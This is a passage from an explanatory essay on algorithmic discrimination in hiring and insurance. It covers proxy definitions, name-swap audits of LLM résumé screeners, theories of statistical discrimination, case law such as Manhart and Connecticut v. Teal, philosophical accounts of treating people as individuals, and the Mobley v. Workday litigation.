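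A narrower definition depends on why the input predicts the outcome. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link with that group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites a stricter version from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its link with a protected group.

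To illustrate the strict version, suppose the employer in the example knows only whether each applicant lives in a certain postcode. Most people there belong to group B. Within each group, residents and non-residents do equally well in the job.

| Share who would perform well | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lives in the postcode | 59% of 100 | 45.5% of 300 | 49% of 400 |
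| Lives elsewhere | 59% of 500 | 45.5% of 100 | 57% of 600 |

The last column makes the postcode look useful, since applicants from elsewhere are eight percentage points more likely to perform well. The other columns show that all of this comes from group membership. With X for the input, Y for performance and Z for the group,

P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = P(Y = 1 | Z).

Once the group is known, the postcode does not help predict performance, so an employer who prefers applicants from elsewhere is in effect preferring group A. The scores in the original example are different because, within each group, people with higher scores perform better.

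Prince and Schwarcz argue that learning algorithms will find such proxies on their own. If a forbidden trait predicts the target and no other input captures the same information directly, training will give weight to any input that can replace the trait. Their examples include insurers that are barred from using genetic test results. A model trained on customers' spending or viewing habits could recover part of the same risk information, and the insurer might never notice. The trait may instead predict the recorded label only because the labels are biased, which bears on whether the employer can justify its model.

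The strict version rarely fits real data. A postcode may reveal race but also the length of the commute, which can affect how long someone stays in a job. Prince and Schwarcz's "at least partly" avoids this problem but makes almost any correlated input a possible proxy, so a court would have to decide how large a part is too large. Sharma objects that the definition makes the same input a proxy in one model and not in another, depending on what the model predicts. That seems right for a legal test, because the applicant's complaint is about why she was refused this job, and her postcode might be relevant to emergency call-outs but not to office work.

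Under causal definitions, an input is a proxy if the protected attribute influences it and it in turn influences the decision. A gap in a work history after childbirth fits this definition easily. The link between race and postcode is harder to classify, because a family may live where it does as a result of discrimination against its grandparents, and people disagree about whether that is an effect of the applicant's own race. Applying the definition requires a causal diagram, and the data alone cannot show which diagram is right. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that existing definitions variously rely on statistical association, causal effects and intentions. Two experts can therefore agree on all the facts about a model but disagree about whether it uses a proxy.

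Sharma proposes to measure something simpler, an input's "proxy capacity", meaning how well one could recreate the protected attribute from that input alone. The method looks for the most revealing value or range of the input, the one with the highest share of group members, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold

T = kπ ÷ (1 − π + kπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and k is the strength of evidence required, measured as how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. With k = 19, the threshold is 93% for a group that makes up 40% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A flat threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, since a value would have to be about 614 times more common inside the 3% group than outside it.

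Checking an input's most revealing value catches proxies that averages miss. In one of Sharma's artificial data sets, an input had a correlation of 0.02 with group membership, but in one range of its values 91% of people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. In a 2018 data set on Californians' incomes, with k set at 3, the method flagged education as a proxy for being in the census category "some other race". That group made up about 12% of the records and at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28%.

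The method measures how much an input reveals, but it cannot determine how much is acceptable. Each company picks its own k, and Sharma suggests using accepted inputs, such as credit scores, as reference points, which builds existing practice into the standard. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The method also examines only one input at a time. Each of the five evening-course inputs described earlier has a strength of 2, so all would pass even with k = 3, although together they identify some applicants' group with 96% confidence. Sharma accepts this limit and leaves combinations of inputs to disparate impact analysis.

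Duke Power's diploma rule would also have passed. According to 1960 census figures, Black men in North Carolina were 1.3 times as likely as white men to lack a diploma, and white men were 2.8 times as likely as Black men to have one. Diploma status was too weak an indicator of race to count as a stand-in for it, but the rule still kept most Black men out of the better jobs.

### Changing only the trait

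Another test is whether the same person would have fared differently with a different race or sex, regardless of how the model works. American courts reason this way. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, because changing only the employee's sex would have changed the outcome.

Economists apply the same idea to employers by sending them invented job applications that differ only in the name. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

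Any classifier whose inputs leave out race will pass this test, because changing an applicant's race changes neither the inputs nor the score. The employer's model in the worked example would pass even if it used all five evening courses. The test is more useful for large language models, which employers now use to read résumés, because a résumé contains the applicant's name.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned education, experience and skills, then added names that signalled race and sex, so any systematic difference in scores had to come from the names. They also calculated the effect of hiring everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the applicants.

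| Name suggests | Score compared with white men | Chance of being hired compared with white men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black woman | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White woman | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black man | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

The higher scores of Black women largely offset the lower scores of Black men, so an auditor who compared only Black and white applicants would have found a gap of 0.07 points and might have stopped there. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the researchers' summary of the version they published in 2025, reports the same pattern in leading models, with an advantage for women and a disadvantage for Black men.

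*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a newer audit, reached a different result. It asked fourteen models whether to call applicants back for about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, four showed no clear difference and nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3 points, though two of those nine results were weak enough to be chance. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or sex.

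Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models overcorrected at first and then stabilised. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from the earlier period. Whatever the cause, a preference for Black or female applicants would not be legally safe for an employer, because Title VII also protects white and male applicants.

The two audits also got different results for GPT-3.5, which favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for scores and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The form of the question may matter as much as the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran that supports this. They tested job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned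 comparisons showed a reliable effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons, while switching between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of the names. An employer therefore learns little from a published audit of the model it has bought, and needs to test its own prompt on its own jobs, in the form it uses.

Average gaps can also hide what happened to individuals. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave a callback to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. These cases partly cancel out in the average, but disparate treatment is a wrong done to a person, and each applicant rejected in these pairs would have had a callback under the other name. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also change its answer when one white name replaces another. An auditor could check this by swapping names within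 each racial group and counting how often the answer changes.

### Whether anyone can change race alone

Some scholars doubt that the test makes sense even in principle. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that race cannot be switched while the rest of a person stays the same. Race consists partly of where people have been able to live, which schools they went to and how others have treated them, which a paired test holds fixed. Anyone who designs such a test therefore has to decide which differences belong to race and which are fair grounds for a decision, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

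In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed getting around part of this problem by varying what the decision-maker perceives. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a résumé, so résumé audits can validly test how a model responds to a signal. This doesn't help with a credit model that receives no such signal, where the dispute is about the applicant's address, job and borrowing history. Counterfactual fairness, a formal criterion, also requires specifying how those facts would have differed if the applicant's race had been different, so it needs a causal model of how race affects a person's life.

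Résumé audits can also miss discrimination, because a name is only one cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites findings that the prose of résumés still reveals demographic identity after identifying details are removed, and that models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone. A model that ignored names could pass the audit and still respond to how an applicant writes.

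### Direct discrimination without a hostile motive

British and European courts can sometimes avoid searching for intent. In *James v Eastleigh*, the majority asked whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. This resembles the question in *Bostock*, but the House of Lords applied it to pension age, a criterion that stood in for sex. British judges have since looked for criteria that match a protected attribute as exactly as pension age did, and few inputs to a classifier do.

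The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. The complainant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma. The court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, and left that finding to the Bulgarian court. A policy based on a belief about Roma people would meet this test even if the company did not dislike them and some residents were not Roma.

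Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) build on this case law in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* to argue that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, because the criterion the model has learned is inseparable from a protected attribute. Most scholars treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, which a company can justify. Amazon's résumé screener reportedly marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Many women's résumés lack the word, but very few men's contain it, so the penalty falls almost entirely on women. If that counts as direct discrimination, it makes no difference that nobody at Amazon wanted the result or that the word helped to predict the labels.

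The argument is strong for a single revealing word and weaker for inputs that reveal a group only in combination. If courts insist on exact correspondence, a developer can escape liability by using a proxy that matches the group slightly less than perfectly. If they accept any combination of inputs from which someone could infer ethnicity, most models with rich data risk liability, including accurate ones that don't rely on the inference. The test in *CHEZ* falls between these two because it depends on the reason behind the practice, but a trained model has no beliefs about a group, only weights that fit past cases. A court could instead ask whether the inputs still predict the outcome within each group, as in the postcode example. If they do not, the model is sorting people by group, and the company should have no more right to justify it than if it had asked people which group they belong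 to.

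## Whether judging a person by group statistics is wrong

A company that sorts people by group can still defend itself by arguing that its generalisations are true. An employer who prefers applicants from outside a certain postcode, for example, may be right about the averages. But economists and philosophers have long doubted that discrimination always involves an error, such as believing that women can't do a job they do well. If it did, a sufficiently accurate model could not discriminate. Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have ruled against practices when nobody challenged the statistics behind them.

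### Discrimination without prejudice or error

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to estimate what it doesn't know about a person. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the theoretical literature, starts from the models of Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973).

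Phelps considered an employer who sees an applicant's test result but not the ability behind it. Any test result is partly luck. The employer also knows the average ability in the applicant's group, and the best estimate mixes the two:

estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × result.

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences in ability rather than chance. The employer's estimate equals the test result if r is 1, and the group mean if r is 0, because the result is then only noise. The formula is correct when ability and test errors both follow a bell curve.

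Suppose two groups both average 50 and one applicant from each scores 80. The test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, perhaps because its designers tried it out mainly on the first. The estimates are

- first group: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74
- second group: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65

The employer is unprejudiced and correctly believes that the groups are equally able, yet it rates one applicant nine points lower than the other for the same result. If it hires anyone with an estimate of at least 70, applicants from the first group need a score of 75 and those from the second need 90.

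The second group's estimates still average 50, so the employer has not underrated the group as a whole. Its low scorers gain, because a score of 20 becomes an estimate of 35 in the second group and only 26 in the first. Its best performers lose, and they are the people most likely to apply for selective jobs. They could fairly complain that the employer should have bought a better test.

When the groups' means differ, the same formula penalises members of the group with the lower mean, even if the test is equally reliable for everyone. With a reliability of 0.8 and group means of 50 and 40, a score of 80 becomes 74 in the first group and 72 in the second.

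Phelps took the differences between groups as given, but Arrow showed how employers' beliefs could create them. Suppose that training costs a worker $5,000 and a skilled job is worth $15,000 more than an unskilled one. Employers expect members of group A to be trained, and give the skilled job to 60% of those who are. They doubt that members of group B are trained, and give the job to only 20% of those who are. Training is then worth $9,000 on average to someone in A but only $3,000, less than it costs, to someone in B, so people in A train and people in B do not. Employers then find few trained workers in group B, which seems to confirm their original belief.

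Coate and Loury developed this idea in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), where employers' negative beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling even though the groups start out identical. A classifier trained on data from such a labour market would accurately learn the resulting difference between the groups. No single employer could end the cycle by ignoring the prediction, because it would just end up hiring untrained people while every other employer carried on as before.

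### Two courts that rejected true averages

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made them contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, although it accepted the life expectancy figures.

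Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the statute's ban on discriminating against "any individual". He wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" is not enough to disqualify a person it does not fit. Many of the department's women would die sooner than the average man, and those women would have taken home less pay throughout their careers without receiving anything extra in retirement.

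The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Stevens answered that lower-risk people always subsidise higher-risk people in insurance. Healthy people subsidise the medical care of the less healthy, and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. Actuaries could probably find differences in life expectancy between races too, but Congress had ruled out race and sex as grounds for treating employees differently.

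The result depends mostly on this last point. The fact that some women die young cannot by itself explain the result, because every generalisation has exceptions, including the generalisation that people with good test results do good work. Stevens's opinion forbids employers to predict "individual risks, like individual performance" from the traits listed in Title VII, but leaves them free to predict from other things.

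Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had written *Griggs*, dissented on this point. He agreed that an employer may not refuse women heavy work because most women are thought less strong than men, since a particular woman can prove the employer wrong. But no woman can prove in advance how long she will live, so Burger saw nothing wrong with using the best statistics available. Justice Harry Blackmun had similar doubts about demanding individual analysis in insurance. Burger also found it odd that the majority would let an employer give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where insurers could use the same sex-based tables. The Court narrowed this exception in 1983, when it ruled that employers may not themselves offer annuities that pay women less each month.

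Burger's distinction is relevant to hiring models. A rejected applicant could in theory disprove a low score by doing the job well, but the rejection takes away her chance.

European law reached a similar result for private insurance. A 2004 directive required member states to stop insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but states could opt out where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's opt-out for life insurance. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010), the advocate general advising the court, recommended striking down the directive's opt-out. She accepted that insurers must assess people in groups, because nobody can foresee one person's accidents or illnesses. But she thought it would be plainly improper to charge people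 different medical premiums according to skin colour, even if the risk of skin cancer varied with it, and she saw no reason to protect sex less strongly than race.

Kokott also questioned what the averages showed, because life expectancy depends on work, diet, drinking, drugs and exercise, which have become less closely linked to sex as men's and women's lives have become more alike. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" because it was easy to record and check, but she did not think this convenience could justify the practice.

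The judges agreed with her about the result but gave a narrower reason. The European Court of Justice's *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) points out that the directive itself aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as comparable for that purpose. An exemption with no end date worked against this aim, so the court declared it invalid from December 21, 2012. The ruling therefore does not establish that accurate statistics can never justify treating the sexes differently.

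Neither decision stops a company from generalising. If anything, Kokott's reasoning gives insurers a reason to generalise from many details of a customer's work and habits instead of from one crude fact. A classifier with hundreds of inputs does this, and it can leave out sex.

### Whether more detail makes a judgement individual

The employer in the worked example also leaves out group membership, and rejects 600 people. Of these, 216 would have performed well: 114 from group A (90 who scored 0.5 and 24 who scored 0.2) and 102 from group B (70 who scored 0.5 and 32 who scored 0.2). Each of the 216 could say, "Other people with similar records may do badly, but that is no reason to reject me." The chapter *Differences That Make a Difference* imagines the same protest, "Don't judge me by my group!", from an ambitious young woman whom an employer expects to leave and raise children, though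 she has never considered doing so.

The philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), doubts that this complaint is a good one, because all decisions rely on generalisations. A city that bans certain breeds of dog generalises about breeds, and an owner may protest that her own dog is gentle. If the city tests every dog instead, it generalises from behaviour in tests to behaviour in parks. An employer who drops its classifier and interviews everyone still has to infer how people will work from how they talk for an hour. So Schauer thinks the common belief that it is wrong to rely on sound but imperfect generalisations "may not even be plausible" (quoted in Beeghly 2018, *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*).

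If Schauer is right, the 216 can ask for a better generalisation but not for a judgement that involves no generalisation. They could still object that a crude rule may be unreasonable when a more precise one would be easy to use, or that an interview may reveal something the model missed. Schauer's argument also gives no reason to treat all generalisations alike, so a person can fully accept it and still think that employers should not generalise from race.

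Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many classes at once. Take an applicant from group B who scores 0.8. Of all 1,000 applicants, 53.6% would perform well, compared with 45.5% of applicants from group B and 80% of applicants who score 0.8. All three figures are correct, so we can't state her chances of performing well without first choosing a class. Statisticians and philosophers call this choice the reference class problem.

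The usual advice is to take the narrowest class for which there are good data. Suppose the employer adds a short work sample to the model, and this splits the 140 applicants from group B who scored 0.5 into two halves:

| New score | Applicants | Would perform well |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 70 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 14 |

This is an improvement, because rejecting all 140 would lose the employer 70 good workers, while rejecting only those with the lower score would lose it 14. But those 14 people are in the same position as before. The employer still judges them by what is usual among people who resemble them, and has changed only which people it counts as similar.

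The employer also can't keep narrowing the class until it contains one person, because a class with nobody else in it provides no past results from which to predict. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, so with hundreds of inputs almost every applicant is unique, and no past employee matches her exactly. The model instead uses the results of people who match her in part, and its fitted weights determine which partial matches count and how much. Her score therefore still comes from other people's results, though it may look like a verdict on her alone because nobody else has her record. She also finds it harder to object, because she can't identify the people the model has compared her with.

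### What it means to treat someone as an individual

Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, separates two meanings of treating people as individuals. In the thin sense, it means deciding case by case with plenty of information. His example is Harry Redknapp, an English football manager whom one of his players praised for adjusting training to each person and making exceptions. People can treat dogs as individuals in this sense too. Deciding this way is useful when mistakes have serious consequences and information is easy to get, and a classifier with hundreds of inputs can do it better than most managers. In the thick sense, treating someone as an individual is a form of respect owed only to persons.

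In a 2011 article, the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen concluded that the supposed right to be treated as an individual gives little support to a ban on statistics. He defines treating someone as an individual as using all the relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical", to decide how to treat her. An employer who takes account of accurate statistics about women meets this standard if he also reads the candidate's application, but fails it if he rejects her because of her sex without reading it.

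Under this definition, treating an applicant as an individual can require considering group membership, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the definition against discrimination. In the example with the unreliable test, the employer needs to know the applicant's group to judge how far to trust a score of 80, so ignoring it would mean failing to treat the applicant as an individual. Stevens drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the word "individual" in *Manhart*. Both views lead to the same conclusion about the hiring model in the worked example, but only because its scores are calibrated and group membership would add no information to them.

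Beeghly objects that the definition cannot explain why anyone is wronged. If Fatima ignores some available information about a cup in her cupboard, she has not treated the cup as an individual, but she has done nothing immoral. Something about persons must make it wrong to ignore information about them, and the definition leaves that out. It also excuses people who could not have known better. Beeghly imagines a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. He has no reasonable access to better information, so by the definition he treats them as individuals, yet his judgement of them is clearly wrong.

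Eidelson first argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect, choose, and make their lives partly their own. On his account, respecting them as individuals involves two conditions. The character condition requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which she has shaped her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The agency condition requires predictions about her choices to leave room for her to choose otherwise.

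This account explains why it is insulting for a shopkeeper to notice only a Black student's race when he comes in. The shopkeeper disregards the student's clothes, manner and conduct, which are all evidence of who he has made himself. The account permits statistics, and even inferences from race, as long as they don't replace such evidence. Eidelson argues that ignoring race can sometimes be disrespectful. If bias has lowered an applicant's grades or references, a college that takes them at face value underestimates what she has achieved.

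Under the character condition, the kind of inputs a classifier uses matters more than the number. An employer may learn more about an applicant's choices from three facts about courses she finished and projects she led than from three hundred about where she grew up and what her neighbours earn. But a model gives weight to a choice only as far as it helped to predict the labels. If people who took a certain evening course did slightly worse in the past, the model may lower the score of an applicant who gave up her evenings to take it. It is hard to say whether that is "reasonable weight". It may be reasonable as a prediction, but most people would feel that the employer had misunderstood what she did.

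The agency condition is easier for a model to meet. Beeghly points out that a statistical claim is only about what is likely, so the person remains free to do something else. An employer who thinks biology forces women to love babies denies them a choice, but one who thinks most women love babies does not. Similarly, a predicted probability of 0.2 that an applicant will stay in the job for a year doesn't imply that the applicant is unable to stay. An employer who treats that score as a fact about the applicant's character adds a claim that is not part of the prediction.

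Beeghly's example of the man on the bus is also a problem for Eidelson's account, because the man has no evidence of the protesters' choices and may believe that they chose freely and badly. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only when combined with a deeper principle such as respect. Eidelson accepts that this failure does not explain every case of wrongful stereotyping.

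Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, think autonomy is the wrong basis for explaining what it means to treat someone as an individual, because someone can violate a person's autonomy, for instance by locking her up, without ignoring her individuality. They propose that people should take notice of each other as agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. In their example, a college admissions officer throws out Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The group is not an agent, and its crime rate reveals nothing about what Muhammad wants or intends. Many inputs that improve a classifier's predictions also reveal nothing about a person's wants or intentions, so more models would be wrongful under this proposal than under Eidelson's. An insurer's use of accident rates by neighbourhood,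 a practice many people accept, could also be wrongful.

### Evidence connected to the person

The 216 could also express their complaint by saying that the employer had no evidence about *them*. Judith Jarvis Thomson examined this idea for court cases in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). Suppose a cab injures a pedestrian at night, and all that anyone knows is that Red Cab runs six of the ten cabs in town. There is a 60% chance that a Red Cab vehicle was responsible, which meets the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts ordinarily apply. Most people still think it would be wrong to make the company pay on this evidence alone, but they feel differently if a witness says the cab was red.

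Thomson's explanation is causal. If the witness is right, she says the cab was red because it was red. The company's market share has no such connection with the accident, so a court that relied on it could reach the correct verdict only by luck.

Thomson's distinction cannot transfer directly to hiring, because next year's performance can't cause anything in this year's application, but a shared cause can serve instead. An applicant's skill can produce both a good work sample today and good work next year, so the sample is connected to the outcome through the applicant herself, while the postcode in the earlier example is connected to it only through group membership. By this test a classifier can use individualised evidence, but adding inputs does not guarantee that it will, because training can make it rely on any input that predicts the labels. Two applicants might both score 0.5, one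 because her work sample was mediocre and the other because people from her college had often done badly, and only the second would have Thomson's complaint.

Critics reply that the contrast between individualised evidence and statistics is exaggerated. A witness identifies colours correctly some percentage of the time, and a court that believes her relies on that percentage, even if no one has measured it. Hiring also differs from a trial in purpose, because a court that holds Red Cab liable blames it for something, while an employer with 400 places and 1,000 applicants must reject 600 people on some basis. The demand for individualised evidence is therefore weaker in hiring than where a model's output resembles an accusation, as when a benefits agency flags a claimant for fraud.

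### Demeaning treatment

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong because of what it expresses, not because of the quality of the evidence behind it. In her view, treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person who does it, not on that person's motives. A school demeans nobody by making pupils with surnames from A to M use the left-hand door, but assigning doors by race would be demeaning because of the history of segregation.

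Unlike the arguments about evidence, this explains well why some traits are more sensitive than others. It also explains why an accurate generalisation can still wrong someone. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a prosecutor who had removed Black jurors from a white defendant's trial. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the removal did not dishonour the jurors, because all groups tend to have their own sympathies. The majority answered that a juror removed for her race would feel dishonoured.

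But social meanings can be mistaken or unfortunate. Eidelson points out that a society may come to regard an act as disrespectful even though it breaks no deeper moral rule. This can prevent valuable measures, such as assigning pupils to schools to promote integration. The demeaning account also fits *Manhart* badly, because being told that one will probably live a long time is not much of an insult. Blackmun called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing" factor.

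The view that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people explains little about most classifiers. A small negative weight on one of several hundred inputs has no social meaning, because nobody knows it is there. Amazon's penalty for the word "women's" acquired a social meaning once people heard about it. The view seems incomplete, because it would let a company avoid much of the problem by using a model too complicated for anyone to find an insult in it.

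### Harm that accumulates

The accounts so far look for a wrong in how an employer forms its judgement of a person. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) instead considers the combined effect of many accurate judgements. If a society gives some groups worse schools and fewer opportunities, their members will on average have worse prospects. If an algorithm's predictions did not reflect this, either the predictions would be distorted or the groups would not really be disadvantaged.

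Eidelson argues that inequality is especially harmful when it falls along lines of race or sex. Employers start to use the visible trait as a shortcut for judging candidates, and members of the disadvantaged group respond by investing less in skills, as in Arrow's model. Where people live and socialise mostly within their own group, one person's setback also deprives her relatives and neighbours of contacts and opportunities. If the group is already stigmatised, others are more likely to blame it for its position than to help. Employers renew this pattern each time they accurately choose the best candidates.

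This objection would apply even if an employer knew exactly how well each applicant would perform, so it does not depend on the 216. Better data would help many of them, but if the 400 most capable applicants came mostly from group A, the pattern would remain. The obvious reply is that a single employer would have to bear the burden of a problem it did not cause and cannot solve, and that an applicant from A who loses a place for the sake of the pattern has done nothing to deserve it. Eidelson's argument gives a reason to discount accurate predictions, but it does not establish how much an employer should give up.

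Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a different account of why accurate predictions can be unjust, which focuses on the individual. She argues that if an action would make an earlier injustice worse, that is a reason against it. Her first example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more, adding a financial loss to the harm of the abuse. In another example, Aliyah went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded. An employer who rejects her for lack of skills relies on a direct result of that injustice and extends it into her working life. Hellman thinks other considerations can outweigh this reason, so an employer may still reject Aliyah if the job truly requires the skills.

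More inputs may not help here. Hellman describes a lender who stops relying mainly on income because employers' discrimination has lowered the incomes of Black applicants such as Darnell. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but unfair pay may have affected those too. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson similarly argues that racial inequality in criminal justice risk assessment comes from prediction itself, which uses the past to guess the future. She considers excluding inputs linked to race superficial at best.

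Hellman and Eidelson would divide the rejected applicants differently. Suppose that unjust schooling explains why group B has fewer high scores. The employer correctly judged that 198 of the people it rejected from group B would not have performed well, so they have no complaint about accuracy. On Hellman's account, many of them still have a serious complaint about injustice, as does any rejected applicant from group A who went to an equally neglected school. On Eidelson's account, rejecting someone from group B adds to the pattern between the groups, whatever that person's schooling was like, but rejecting the applicant from group A does not.

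Hellman agrees that such patterns do harm but denies that they account for the whole objection. Her version is harder to apply, because an employer seldom knows which applicants lack skills because of injustice and which because of bad luck or lack of interest. It also leaves unclear how closely someone must be involved with an injustice to compound it. Eidelson's version requires only comparing how the groups fare, which an employer can do from its own records.

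## Measuring disparate impact

A court comparing how two groups fare will want to know which practice caused the difference, whom to count, how to measure the gap and whether it is large enough to matter. Each answer can change the result.

### Which practice to challenge

A plaintiff under Title VII must normally identify a particular employment practice, which is hard when many people make decisions in their own way. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a group of women tried to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million Wal-Mart employees over pay and promotion, which the company left largely to local managers. The Supreme Court held by five to four that they could not sue as a class because they had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. The majority repeated an earlier remark that a class action would clearly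 be appropriate if an employer had used a biased test on every applicant.

A classifier looks more like the test than like the managers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, relies on this similarity in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software for handling job applications, and Mobley says that companies using it rejected him more than 100 times. He sued in 2023. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but in July 2024 she let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

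The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Judge Lin wrote that he had "substantially alleged the existence of a unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She reasoned that whether the system has a disparate impact is the same question for all of them, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. At that stage the plaintiff's allegations need only be plausible, so she did not decide whether the software is in fact a single practice. A judge examines the evidence more closely later.

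*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes of applicants. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Workday's reply of November 10, which opposes certification and asks her to break up the age group, now more than 15,000 people. Workday says that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features, which two companies built and trained on different data and which each customer can switch on or off. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most people in that group. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

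Workday's argument about separate features is serious, because an employer that never switched a feature on did not use it to reject anyone. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applications would end in rejection or silence even if the features did a lot of harm. According to testimony that Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) cites in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. It would be better to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, with and without the features.

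An employer may also select people in several stages, and a later stage can hide the effect of an earlier one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates, and argued that this final result left nobody with a claim. The Supreme Court disagreed by five to four, holding that Title VII protects individuals, so the agency could not make up for excluding some Black candidates by promoting others. The dissenters found this inconsistent, because a disparate impact claim is itself about group results.

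Suppose the employer in the worked example has 200 jobs and uses its model to choose 400 people to interview. It then hires 120 people from group A and 80 from group B, which is 20% of each group. Under *Teal*, someone from group B whom the model rejected can still claim disparate impact, because the model let through 50% of group A and only 25% of group B. This reasoning applies most clearly when the model acts as a pass mark, like the test in *Teal*. If interviewers see every applicant and treat the score as one factor among several, it is harder to say whom the score excluded.

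### Whom to count

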